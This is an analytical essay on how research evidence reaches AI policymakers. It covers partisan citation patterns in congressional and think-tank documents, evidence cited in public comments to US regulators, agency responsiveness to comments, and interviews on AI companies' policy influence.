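Tax letters are cheap, raise revenue and can be sent by a mayor without anyone's permission, whereas rules for AI developers cost companies money and attract organised opposition. Hjort and colleagues say it is an open question whether lack of information holds back harder and more expensive policies. Zelizer expects information to spread less between legislators on contested issues, where they already know more. Opponents of an AI bill usually brief the same officials with contrary research. Neither experiment included such briefings, so the estimates are probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical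 effect.

AI safety research also differs in the kind of evidence it provides, although some of it resembles the studies in these experiments. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a harmful task with and without an AI system, has participants and a control group, and a model evaluation has a number of attempts. But a forecast of catastrophe usually has no sample, because nobody has observed the event and counted how often it happens. Officials in Brazil and at the World Bank workshops took more notice of sample size than of any other sign of quality. An official who reads a forecast has to assess the reasoning herself or, more likely, decide whether she trusts the forecaster.

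Even where there is a sample, a bigger one may not help much. The calculation for the Brazilian mayors implied that if an official seriously doubts whether a result applies to her situation, no number of participants would justify giving it a weight of more than about a half. Similarly, if the AI Security Institute made a thousand attempts on its undefended network instead of ten, a bank would still not know whether the model could get past the bank's security team. For this sort of research, the aspect of evidence quality that could improve most is often how well the evidence fits the claim, which these experiments measured least.

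It is hard to predict even the direction of some of the biases. If Toma and Bell's elasticity held for enormous changes in scale, which is a very strong assumption, a programme that helped 1,000 times as many people would seem only about 10 times as valuable. Officials would then care far too little about the difference between a local accident and a global catastrophe. The halo effect might instead make a frightening result look better supported than it is. But Spohn and colleagues tested the benefits of programmes, not warnings, and Vivalt and Coville's respondents gave less weight to bad news. An official might overrate an alarming study or discount it, and I would not put much confidence in any guess about which is more common.

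A direct test of whether evidence quality matters would not be hard to design. Researchers could send legislative offices the same conclusion from the same organisation, citing a controlled study of 400 people to some offices and an uncontrolled study of 20 to others. They could then track what the offices do with the bill as well as which links they click.

Until someone runs a test like that, the flawed bill in Zelizer's experiment is perhaps the most useful precedent. The legislators he briefed learned of a specific defect in the bill's text, which they could check without accepting a forecast or changing their views about veterans. AI safety research sometimes offers the same kind of information, for example that a legal threshold would miss the models it is meant to cover. I expect the quality of the evidence to matter more in such cases than in the argument over whether catastrophe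 is likely, although I am basing this on a single bill about something else.

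## Research cited in government and think-tank documents

Policy documents contain millions of citations going back decades, so these citations cover far more of policymaking than the experiments do. They can't establish that research influenced policy, for the reasons the British ministers' letter illustrated. But in large numbers they show which research reaches policy documents and whether political opponents draw on the same studies.

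### How Overton finds citations

Most recent studies of research cited in policy documents use Overton, an index of such documents that opened in 2019. It includes anything written mainly for or by policymakers, and counts a ministry's strategy, a committee transcript and a think tank's pamphlet as one document each. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Overton finds references. Software scans each document for text that resembles a reference, picks out elements such as the title and year, and searches for them in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to scholarly works. A similar search of Overton's own collection finds references from one policy document to another.

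The June 2025 copy of Overton that Murat and colleagues analysed held about 17.5 million documents from 2,534 organisations. Overton had detected scholarly references in only 7.7% of them, although one document cited 14,633 works. The share with a detected reference was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7% for governments, which supplied 85.7% of the documents.

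The government rate may be low because officials seldom consult research, consult it without citing it, or cite it in ways that Overton's software misses. The software works best on Western reference styles and has trouble with work that lacks a DOI, as much local literature does. English-language documents make up 67.1% of the collection but supply 83.3% of its scholarly references. Japan ranks near the top for number of documents and near the bottom for references, but this does not show that Japanese officials ignore science.

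Changes in the mix of documents can also create false trends. Across the whole index, newer documents are less likely to cite research than older ones. Murat and colleagues think this is partly because a growing share are government documents, which rarely cite research. At the rates above, a collection split evenly between government and think-tank documents would have a citation rate of about 18%. If nine in ten were government documents, the rate would be about 7%, even if neither group had changed how often it cited research.

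It is also rare for a paper to be cited in a policy document. Murat and colleagues quote two counts that used Altmetric, an older service than Overton. Of nearly 11.3 million papers published between 2000 and 2014, 0.32% had a policy citation, and of nearly 12.3 million published between 2012 and 2018, about 1.12% did. Overton detects more scholarly references than Altmetric, so its counts should be higher. Still, the great majority of papers never receive a policy citation, so the lack of one is almost no evidence that a paper is weak.

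In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) checked whether the index tracks anything beyond reference lists by comparing its counts with the policy influence that researchers had reported for grants starting between 2014 and 2020. The correlation was highest, at 0.70, for grants from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. For most funders, the counts correlated more strongly with influence of all kinds than with reported citations alone. This is mildly encouraging, but researchers' reports are not independent of the citations, since someone who knows that a ministry cited her paper will probably report that as influence.

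### Citations by party

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, used Overton to compare how the two main American parties use science. They examined 49,345 reports and hearings of congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning, and matched the references to a database of 122 million scientific publications. They estimate that the share of documents citing science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

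Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. For think tanks, a logistic regression found that the odds of citing science were more than five times as high for documents from left-leaning organizations as for those from right-leaning ones. The difference in likelihood may be smaller than that ratio of odds suggests. If, for illustration, 15% of right-leaning documents cited science, five times the odds would mean that 47% of left-leaning ones did, about three times the share.

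The best evidence that party control affects how much science committees cite comes from committees that changed hands. In the two-year Congress after a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained on average 196 more citations of science. Furnas and colleagues found no comparable change in the Congresses before a switch. A committee's jurisdiction stays the same when control changes, so differences between, say, health and defence committees can't explain the increase. But the committee's agenda does change, and a new majority may simply pick subjects with a larger scientific literature.

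Many of the citations attributed to committees come from witnesses. The partisan gap was widest in hearing documents, which consist mainly of transcripts and prepared statements. A paper cited in a witness's footnotes counts towards the party in control, even if no member looked at it and even if the minority invited the witness. Such mislabelling would tend to blur a partisan difference, so it is unlikely to have created one. But the gap does partly reflect whom committees invite.

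Furnas and colleagues considered several explanations for why Democrats cite more research than Republicans. One is that Republicans trust scientists less. In the team's survey of about 3,500 people in and around American government, 96.0% of Democrats trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. Another is that American scientists, who are mostly Democrats, may choose questions that interest Democratic politicians, which would give those politicians more to cite. The researchers also tested whether Republicans used hearings more for partisan display, and found little sign of it.

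These findings don't show whether either party uses science selectively. A party that cites twice as much research might be citing everything relevant, or more of the papers that support its views.

### Overlap and the null model

A better sign of selective use is how often the two parties cite the same papers. Furnas and colleagues found that only 5% to 6% of cited papers had citations from both. Some of this low overlap is unavoidable, because many papers have only one policy citation and so cannot be cited by both parties. The researchers therefore needed to know how much overlap there would be if partisanship played no part.

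They estimated it with a permutation test. A computer keeps the number of citations that each paper received and the number that each party made, shuffles the party labels among the citations, and counts how many papers end up with both labels. Repeating this many times gives the overlap to expect by chance, known as the null model. A formula gives nearly the same answer for a single paper. If a share $p$ of all citations comes from Democrats and a paper has $n$ citations, then

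$$\text{probability of citations from both sides} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose Democrats make 60% of the citations. A paper with one citation has no chance of being cited by both parties, a paper with two has a 48% chance, and a paper with five has a 91% chance.

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, returned to the same 424,199 references and reported new shares.

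| Papers counted | Cited by both sides | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Furnas and colleagues: Congress, at least two citations | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Furnas and colleagues: think tanks, at least two citations | 20.5% | 50.6% |
| Furnas and Wang: Congress | 14.88% | 20.82% |
| Furnas and Wang: think tanks | 7.43% | 15.60% |
| Furnas and Wang: Congress and think tanks together | 6.70% | 14.08% |

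The overlap is below chance in every row, but the size of the shortfall depends on the counting method, so it would be unwise to rely on any single percentage. For Congress, the overlap is about half the expected level in the earlier paper and about 70% of it in the later one.

The test also gets weaker as a paper becomes more popular, because a paper needs only one citation from each side to qualify. In Congress, overlap reaches the expected level among papers with at least 14 citations, but this doesn't necessarily show that everyone accepts the best-known science. If each citation had a 90% chance of coming from a Democrat, a paper with 14 citations would still have a 77% chance of counting as bipartisan. The weakness of the test makes the think-tank result more striking. Even among papers with more than 20 citations, overlap stayed below 70% of the expected level, so many well-known papers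 were cited by only one side.

The shuffling removes organisations' citation habits as well as partisanship. If one think tank cites a favourite paper in ten successive reports, the permutation test counts these as ten separate choices, so it is unlikely that all ten would come from the same side by chance. Some of the shortfall probably reflects this kind of repetition.

### Documents on the same subject

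Overlap could also be low because the two parties write about different topics. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's citations suggest that Democrats sometimes write about abortion while Republicans write about insurance costs. Furnas and colleagues therefore compared pairs of documents, one from each side, with nearly identical titles. Overlap within these pairs was still well below the level expected by chance, by a similar margin. Pairs from the same side cited more similar research than pairs from opposite sides.

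One pair of documents was about the minimum wage. The left-of-centre Urban Institute cited several papers on who gains and who loses from an increase, while the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited almost exclusively papers on jobs and labour supply. The two documents cited 62 papers between them, and one paper appeared in both.

This is probably the clearest evidence of selective use in the literature on policy citations, but it is still ambiguous. Both questions are legitimate, and an organisation that cares about employment will read about employment. The reference lists show that neither institute was writing a balanced review, but not whether either knew of the other's studies and left them out or had never come across them. Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate "substantive" from "strategic" citations, and leave that to later work.

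### Scientific impact as a proxy for quality

If evidence quality determined what policymakers cite, the papers they cite should be better than the rest. Assessing the design of 191,244 papers by hand is impractical, so researchers measure impact instead, meaning how often other scientists cite a paper. Furnas and colleagues define a "hit" as a paper in the top 5% of its field and year by citations. Among papers that only Democratic committees cited, 48% were hits, compared with 44% of those that only Republican committees cited. For think tanks, the figures were 44.4% on the left and 38.2% on the right.

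These differences are statistically significant, and Furnas and colleagues conclude that Democratic and left-of-centre organisations cite science closer to what scientists consider important. But the similarity between the parties seems more important. About 5% of randomly selected papers would be hits, and committees under either party cited hits at about nine times that rate. The researchers also found no difference between the parties in Congress when they measured a paper's citations relative to the average for its field.

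*Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) analysed nearly 150,000 articles and found that scholarly citations had the strongest positive association with policy citations. Mentions in news stories and blogs were also associated with more policy citations.

Impact is not a very good proxy for quality. Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract because it is well designed, summarizes a topic conveniently, reports a startling result, or seems wrong to many people. Citation counts don't show whether a study had a control group or whether anyone replicated it. They also don't show whether the study supports the claim in a policy document, since a committee can cite an excellent paper for something the paper never tested.

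In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) linked 230,737 papers cited in the documents of intergovernmental organisations to their authors. They found that a small group of scientists, closely connected by international co-authorship, dominated the flow of research into those documents. These scientists may dominate because their work is better or because of their reputation. Officials who judge research by proxy, as Cash and colleagues described, would produce the same pattern by returning to names they already know.

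Furnas and Wang tested whether papers cited by both sides were prominent only because they dealt with popular subjects. They used a language model that measures similarity in content and citation patterns to pair each of these bipartisan papers with the most similar paper that only one side cited. The difference in prominence remained substantial within the pairs, which suggests that subject matter does not fully explain it. In the full sample, bipartisan papers had about 63 times the average citations for their field, compared with about 35 times for the others. They were also older and less likely to be preprints.

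This comparison roughly controls for subject, but not for study design or the authors' fame. Two papers about the same drug-pricing rule could match closely even if one was a careful natural experiment and the other an opinion survey. Furnas and Wang mention strong evidence, maturity and policy relevance as possible reasons some papers appeal to both sides, but don't claim to know which of these matters. Age matters for AI in particular, because a study of a model released this spring has not had time to become a hit.

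Even a perfect measure of study quality would not detect selective citation. Suppose that many equally sound studies estimate the effect of a policy that has no effect, and that their results differ only by chance. One party cites every study with a positive result, and the other cites every study with a negative one. If the results follow a normal distribution, the average result in each party's bibliography will be about 0.8 standard deviations from the truth, in opposite directions, even though every cited study is sound.

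The data on Congress and think tanks fit this picture fairly well. Both parties seem to require that a paper be prominent before they use it, and politics then influences which of the prominent papers each party uses. If so, improving a study might get it into policy documents without bringing the two sides any closer. Furnas and Wang found that think-tank documents citing bipartisan papers received 36.9% more policy citations than comparable documents, and the difference was larger on the right than on the left. This finding is a correlation, but organisations might gain some reach by citing research that their opponents also accept.

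Researchers could test more directly whether quality matters by tracking policy citations over time. If policymakers care about quality, they should cite a study less after it fails to replicate or its authors correct it, whether or not they liked its result. If only those who disliked the result cite it less, that would be good evidence of selective use.

### Citations in AI policy documents

Almost all of this evidence predates the current debate about AI. The congressional data end with the 116th Congress, almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their one figure relevant to the debate is for computer science, where bipartisan citation ran at only 20% to 25% of the expected rate, compared with roughly half in energy, pharmacology and economics. But computer science is a much wider field than AI, and few of the documents can have dealt with the dangers of advanced models, so the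 figure does not measure how partisan AI safety research is now.

For *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 policy documents about AI and more than 1.6 million links between these and research articles. That is about 160 links per document. The average document in Overton has only 1.36 scholarly references, so long reports or indirect links probably account for much of the total. The researchers sorted the links into four pathways by whether the research reached the document directly or indirectly and whether there was also a reinforcement effect.

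Research can reach policymakers indirectly, through another policy document. A California Assembly committee analysis, for example, quoted the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI risks published by the British government. If the quoted passage rests on an academic study, that study reached the committee through the report without appearing in the committee's own references. If Overton held both documents, it could record a reference from one policy document to the other but no scholarly reference. The pathway would be direct if the committee had cited the study itself. If it had cited both, the study would have reached the committee by two routes, and each might make the other more persuasive.

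Cao and colleagues found that indirect influence was important and came mainly through intergovernmental organisations. Articles from EU countries mostly served the EU and intergovernmental bodies, while American articles supported policymaking at home and abroad. The social sciences provided much of the research behind AI policy, and the natural sciences were becoming more involved.

When a committee cites a review instead of the original studies, it is harder to tell how much the quality of the evidence mattered, because the citation looks the same whether or not the review's writers left out weak studies. If they did, quality influenced the committee even though none of its members assessed the studies; if they were careless, the committee was relying on their reputation.

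In an older and much smaller count, policy documents cited little technical AI research. *MAIR* (2021), a framework for linking research to regulation, compared 196 AI policy documents with 164,105 AI papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints. It matched papers by arXiv number or by title and author, so they didn't need a DOI. Only 37 of the 196 documents cited any of the papers. Together they cited 146, fewer than one in a thousand.

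Preprints matter here because much AI research appears first, or only, in that form. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that preprints made up 41.9% of the research articles cited in public comments to US regulators. Tran and colleagues say this closely matches Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne's finding that preprint citations "in AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

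Suh and Byrne searched the Web of Science, an index of academic journals, for articles containing the words "AI" and "policy", and calculated the share that cited at least one arXiv preprint. In the United States, the share rose from 2.78% in 2015 to 50.37% in 2023, then fell to 37.78% in 2024. In Europe, it rose from 4.84% in 2015 to 38.43% in 2024. Suh and Byrne did not count policy documents, so these figures don't measure what governments cite.

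The two percentages also measure different things. Tran and colleagues calculated the share of cited articles that were preprints, while Suh and Byrne calculated the share of papers that cited any preprint. If every paper cited one preprint among 50 references, the first measure would be 2% and the second 100%. The agreement between 41.9% and 40% is therefore a coincidence, and is not evidence that government documents rely on preprints nearly that much. Among papers that only one party's congressional committees cited, fewer than 2% were preprints, though those figures cover all fields and an earlier period.

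None of these counts separates AI safety papers from other AI research, and no count of their policy citations has turned up elsewhere. Such a count would be hard to produce because many of the most prominent results appear in company reports and on government websites instead of in journals. The AI Security Institute, for example, self-published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Unless those results also have a DOI, a Crossref search would miss them, and Overton could at best record the letters from the ministers and Ofcom as policy documents citing another policy document.

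## Evidence submitted to US regulators in public comments

Public comments show what evidence people gave regulators, including evidence the regulators later ignored. To issue a rule, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite anyone to comment on it, and respond to significant comments when it issues the final version. Anyone who thinks the agency failed to follow this process, known as notice-and-comment, can ask a court to review the decision, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains in *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

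Anyone can submit a comment, but AI companies know more about their own systems than anyone else does. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for one way regulated companies can exploit such an advantage: they gain control over a rule by sending the agency more technical material than its staff or rival groups can process. Wagner partly blamed the courts, because an agency that overlooks something in the record may lose a lawsuit. The agency therefore has to deal with everything it receives, and commenters have no reason to keep their comments short.

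### Counting the evidence in AI comments

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in AI regulation. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of proposed and final rules, for terms such as "frontier model" and "open weight model". They found 40 dockets, the files in which an agency collects the documents for one proceeding. Some were for proposed rules and others for requests for information, in which an agency asks for views before proposing anything. The researchers removed duplicates and more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, mostly from individuals, leaving 2,664. Their regression covers all 2,664 comments but only 26 dockets, so the other 14 probably had no comments that met the criteria.

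The researchers used language models to extract the citations from each comment and compared the results with hand-annotated comments. They accepted near matches, partly because converting PDFs to text had garbled some links. They then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, mostly with simple rules based on the web address.

They also checked some of the later steps. The model that assigned organisations to industries was right in 84 of 100 test cases, and the researchers kept only the assignments it made with high confidence. They found the correct database record for 141 of 161 references and correctly classified 169 of 180 papers as preprints or peer-reviewed articles. Random errors of this size would tend to make differences between groups look smaller, but errors that affect one group more than another could create a false difference.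 Tran and colleagues acknowledge one such problem, which is that their software recognises an organisation's own work more reliably in research articles than on websites.

Longer comments contain more citations, so a raw count might only show who writes at length. The researchers therefore used a regression that compares comments of the same length. Simplified, it is

$$\log(\text{expected citations}) = a + b_{\text{type}} + 1.26\,\log(\text{words}) + \text{organisation} + \text{docket}.$$

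The term $b_{\text{type}}$ is zero for businesses, and for any other type of commenter $e^{b_{\text{type}}}$ is the ratio of its citations to those of a business. For universities $b_{\text{type}}$ is 0.876, so the ratio is 2.4. The coefficient on length is 1.26, so doubling a comment's length also multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4 ($2^{1.26}$). A university's comment therefore has about as many citations as a business comment twice as long. The last two terms allow for organisations that comment repeatedly and for dockets that attract more citations.

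A second regression splits the citations by type of source. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its coefficients for a typical organisation of each kind.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business | Research articles as a share of citations | Websites as a share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 11% | 64% |
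| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 7% | 61% |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 25% | 42% |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.5 | 15% | 64% |
| University | 2.4 | 7.8 | 41% | 43% |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 15% | 65% |

Universities cite research articles in their comments about eight times as often as businesses do. Tran and colleagues give the ratio as 7.84 in their text and 8.16 in a chart, a small difference given the margin of error, which runs from about 5 to 15. For comments of typical length, the model predicts only about one cited research article in every four business comments and about two in each university comment.

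Trade associations cite legal sources about three times as often as businesses do, and government resources about twice as often, but they cite no more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies send informal comments and leave legal and governmental evidence to the associations that represent them. If so, comparing a company with a university understates how much evidence industry as a whole submits.

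### Whether the results count against information capture

Tran and colleagues conclude that their findings complicate the idea that businesses capture regulators through public comments, because businesses supply less evidence of every type. They also think the low numbers conflict with industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy. The findings make it harder to argue that companies overwhelm regulators with published research. They are weaker evidence against information capture in Wagner's sense, because she was concerned about the volume of material, and the regression holds length constant. If a company files 200 pages and a university files 10, the regression adjusts for the difference in length that would worry her.

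The researchers also analysed only the first attachment in each submission. Most of the others were duplicates or supporting material such as research papers and news articles, so excluding them made sense for a study of what commenters cite. But commenters can also burden an agency with supporting material.

The website category is also a problem, particularly for AI safety. It includes more than half of all the citations, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that it covers everything from technical reports to blog posts. AI companies often publish their model evaluations on their own sites. A business that cites one of these evaluations would appear to rely on an informal source, while a university that cites a preprint about the same model would be counted as citing research. Government resources are identified by American government web addresses, so the AI Security Institute's report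 on Claude Mythos Preview would probably also be counted as a website. Where businesses and universities publish must therefore explain some of the eightfold gap between them, though probably not most of it.

Citing its own work is a more direct sign that an organisation is trying to control the information regulators receive. Kathrin Lauber and colleagues had found that food companies cited their own evidence more than other participants did in public health consultations, and Tran and colleagues expected the same of AI companies. About half of business comments contained a self-citation, but no difference between types of commenter remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

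Self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations, with 38 of the 779 commenters in this analysis making 54.8% of the self-citations. These 38 averaged about 55 self-citations each, compared with about 2 for everyone else. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Some may comment often and cite a lot, but organisations still differed widely in self-citation after the researchers adjusted for comment length and total citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that the risk of information capture lies with these organisations, not with industry as a sector.

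Of the research articles that universities cited, 40.3% were their own work, compared with 15.6% for businesses. This contradicts the researchers' claim in their discussion that businesses "most often refer to their own research". When businesses did cite their own research, 64.1% of it was preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. That figure is based on only 117 business self-citations, and the researchers present the difference as a question for further study. Businesses may also have no alternative to citing their own work, since a developer may be the only organisation that has tested an unreleased model.

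Preprints made up 41.9% of the cited research articles, ranging from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups. These differences were not significant once the researchers accounted for comment length and variation between organisations. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues say they do not treat peer review as a measure of quality, so their study shows who supplies more research and how soon they cite it, but not whose research is better.

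### Issue advocates, science arbiters and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using Roger Pielke's 2007 typology, which classifies experts by how they affect the range of options open to a decision-maker. An issue advocate narrows the range by pressing for one option. A science arbiter answers factual questions without recommending an option. An honest broker sets out the available options, and may add to them, so that the decision-maker can choose.

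An agency deciding what to do about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, might hear from all three. An issue advocate would argue against releasing the weights of advanced models and cite research on misuse. A science arbiter would report how easily users can remove a model's safeguards. An honest broker would compare a ban, a licensing requirement, a delay before release and no new rule, including the evidence against each.

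The researchers classify businesses as issue advocates because they cite less and rely mostly on websites. They place universities and government bodies closer to science arbiters because these institutions concentrate on the kinds of evidence they produce themselves. They call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite every type of source two to three times as often as businesses.

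Little supports calling civil society groups honest brokers. Tran and colleagues did not record which policy options a comment endorsed, the basis of Pielke's distinction. They describe their measures as indicators of a comment's *capacity* to broaden or narrow the evidence, but write that civil society groups "are acting as" honest brokers. In their results section, they describe the same groups as drawing on "whatever sources support their position", which is a fair description of an issue advocate.

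The mix of sources also doesn't show that one group is an advocate and the other a broker. Websites make up about 64% of citations for both businesses and civil society groups. Civil society groups cite somewhat more research and fewer government resources, but the main difference is the number of citations, which shows little about balance. A comment that cites thirty studies, all about the dangers of open weights, gives a regulator fewer options than one that cites three studies with conflicting conclusions. The think-tank reports on the minimum wage also cited many papers, but had only one of the 62 in common.

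Research on tobacco offers a better design. In 2017 Natalie Hemmerich, Elizabeth Klein and Micah Berman compared the sources that supporters and opponents of tobacco rules cited in comments to the Food and Drug Administration. Sorting comments by position can show whether each side ignores the other's evidence and which side relies more on researchers with a conflict of interest. Such a conflict would not prove that a study was wrong. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* accepts that a growing literature reports more sponsor-friendly results from industry-funded research, but suggests that funding may result from a scientist's existing views as well as cause bias.

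For AI, researchers could label comments in the same docket as for or against a restriction, then count how many of each comment's sources also appear in comments from the other side. An honest broker's comment should share sources with comments on both sides.

### What agencies do with comments

None of this shows whether the evidence had any effect. Tran and colleagues had no outcome to measure, because many of the proposals and requests for information in their dockets never led to a rule. Studies of other subjects that compared comments with final rules suggest that agencies acknowledge comments much more often than they act on them.

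In the 854 rules covered by Alexander Love's 2026 study, *Hearing, Not Heeding*, about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies have a legal reason to discuss comments they reject. As Levin explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025), courts deciding whether a rule is arbitrary have for decades considered whether the agency answered its commenters. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and described responding as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs most federal rulemaking. An agency that mentions a submitted study in a rule may therefore only be protecting itself against a lawsuit.

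Love's figure is an imperfect measure of how often comments fail. A comment that supports a proposal with good evidence might help the agency resist pressure to weaken it, in which case the text would stay the same because the comment worked. The remaining third may also include changes that the agency would have made anyway.

Other research puts the influence of comments somewhat higher. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro studied highly salient rules, defined by their economic impact, and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes significantly less often. Shapiro counted issues while Love counted citations, so the two results are compatible. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Rashin cites systematic evidence that comments influenced rules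 at the Federal Reserve, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Departments of Transportation and Labor, among others. Comments clearly change some rules, but it is harder to tell whether better evidence makes a comment more likely to succeed.

Kinnard (2026) addresses this question most directly, using comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others, but it did respond more to higher-quality comments. This is surprising if influence depends mostly on access and power, since committee chairs have plenty of both. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and Love's results suggest that most such citations do not accompany a change to the rule. Kinnard also recommends "longer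 and more detailed" comments, but a detailed comment can rest on a poor study, and officials may cite it because it raises more points that they have to answer.

Regulators say that evidence matters. Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne surveyed former EPA regulators for a 2024 study of what shapes federal rules. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health* reports that regulators find data, technical recommendations and a strong scientific case particularly effective. EPA advises commenters to base their arguments on sound reasoning and scientific evidence, and to describe their assumptions. But regulators have a reason to say that they follow the evidence, and they may be thinking of the comments they found useful rather than the ones that changed a rule. In the experiment by Spohn and colleagues, local officials barely distinguished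 a randomised trial from a focus group when they chose between programmes. EPA staff are specialists with more time to read, so they may well judge evidence better, but a survey of opinions can't establish that they do.

Large numbers of comments usually do little by themselves to change a rule. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on EPA rules between 2012 and 2016. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports how the campaigns' requests compared with the final rules on five dimensions, such as which substances a rule covered and when it took effect. The changes matched the request on all five dimensions in 19% of cases and on none in 54%. The campaigns' influence could be smaller than these figures suggest, because a match does not show that the campaign caused the change.

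Many comment campaigns fail, but some succeed. In 2022 the agency that runs Medicare proposed to limit coverage of a new Alzheimer's treatment and to exclude people with Down syndrome. *A review of public comments* found that more than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, came from relatives and carers of people with Down syndrome. The agency removed the exclusion and said so explicitly. The campaign relied on testimony and the number of comments, not on a better study. It may have succeeded because, like the drafting flaw in Zelizer's briefings, it concerned one provision that officials could correct without abandoning the rest of their plan.

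Who sends a comment can matter as well as what it says. In a 2019 Niskanen Center podcast episode, *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies are especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of diverse organisations. Such coalitions may have better information, or their support may signal that a change is politically safe. The law review article *Good Cause for Goodness’ Sake* argues that the comment process gives businesses and other well-resourced groups an outsized role and drains agencies' resources. But Daniel Carpenter has pointed out that a rule close to what businesses wanted does not prove capture, because the agency might have reached the same conclusion from the evidence.

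Agencies also have some control over how much evidence they receive. Rachel Augustine Potter, on the same podcast, described how agencies under pressure from interest groups write complicated proposals and set short comment periods. A short period favours research that already exists, because nobody can run an uplift study in a few weeks. Agencies can also issue a final rule without prior comment if they have good cause to consider it impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, according to GAO, the auditing body that works for Congress. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) describes the Trump administration using this exception to rescind regulations, and the European Commission adopting faster procedures that also limit consultation.

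For AI, the more common problem has been that agencies ask for information and then issue no rule. There is then no final rule in which the agency answers its commenters, and researchers cannot compare a proposal with a final text. When agencies do issue AI rules, researchers could use the approach of *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Costa, Desmarais and Hird), which examined whether the research cited in EPA's analysis of a major emissions rule changed in response to comments. If an agency added a study only after someone submitted it, and changed the rule on the point the study addressed, that would be much better evidence of influence than a count of citations in the comments.

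## What interviews, surveys and hearings show

Public comments show what people told a regulator, but officials seldom write down which study, meeting or phone call changed their minds. Researchers have therefore interviewed people who work on AI policy, surveyed legislators and analysed what senators say in hearings. Interviews can reveal private conversations that are never cited. But people like to describe their decisions as well informed, and they may not know what influenced them.

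### How experts think companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States. They studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

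| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems, standards or measures of harm and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby through private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influence what academics study, through funding and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold important facts, or release only favourable ones |
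| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence coverage through sponsored content, events and personal ties |
| Information overload | 1 | Send officials more material than they can assess |

Information is central to several of these channels. Many more interviewees were concerned about what companies withhold than about information overload, which only one raised. Overload is the form of information capture that worried Wagner, and the one that the literature on public comments would suggest. One example of withholding was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. Withholding information also lowers the quality of everyone else's evidence, because outsiders cannot check a claim about training data they have never seen.

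A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The staffer recalled a hearing where witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, including former senior officials, mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company, and the committee had to separate the two. The staffer also said that companies don't need to pay academics to change their views, since they can support those who already agree with them. A sound study can therefore become prominent because a company liked its conclusion.

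The choice of interviewees limits what can be concluded from these counts. Only two worked or had worked in government, both as congressional staff. The others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Many interviewees were therefore competing with companies for officials' attention. They were well placed to observe that competition, but people who lose a policy argument may blame lobbyists' access rather than the weakness of their own case.

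The questions also concerned industry influence, and the table had no row for a well-designed study. The interviewees largely agreed that companies try to set the agenda, but the interviews do not show how often companies succeed. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Those who worried about capture mostly expected it to produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

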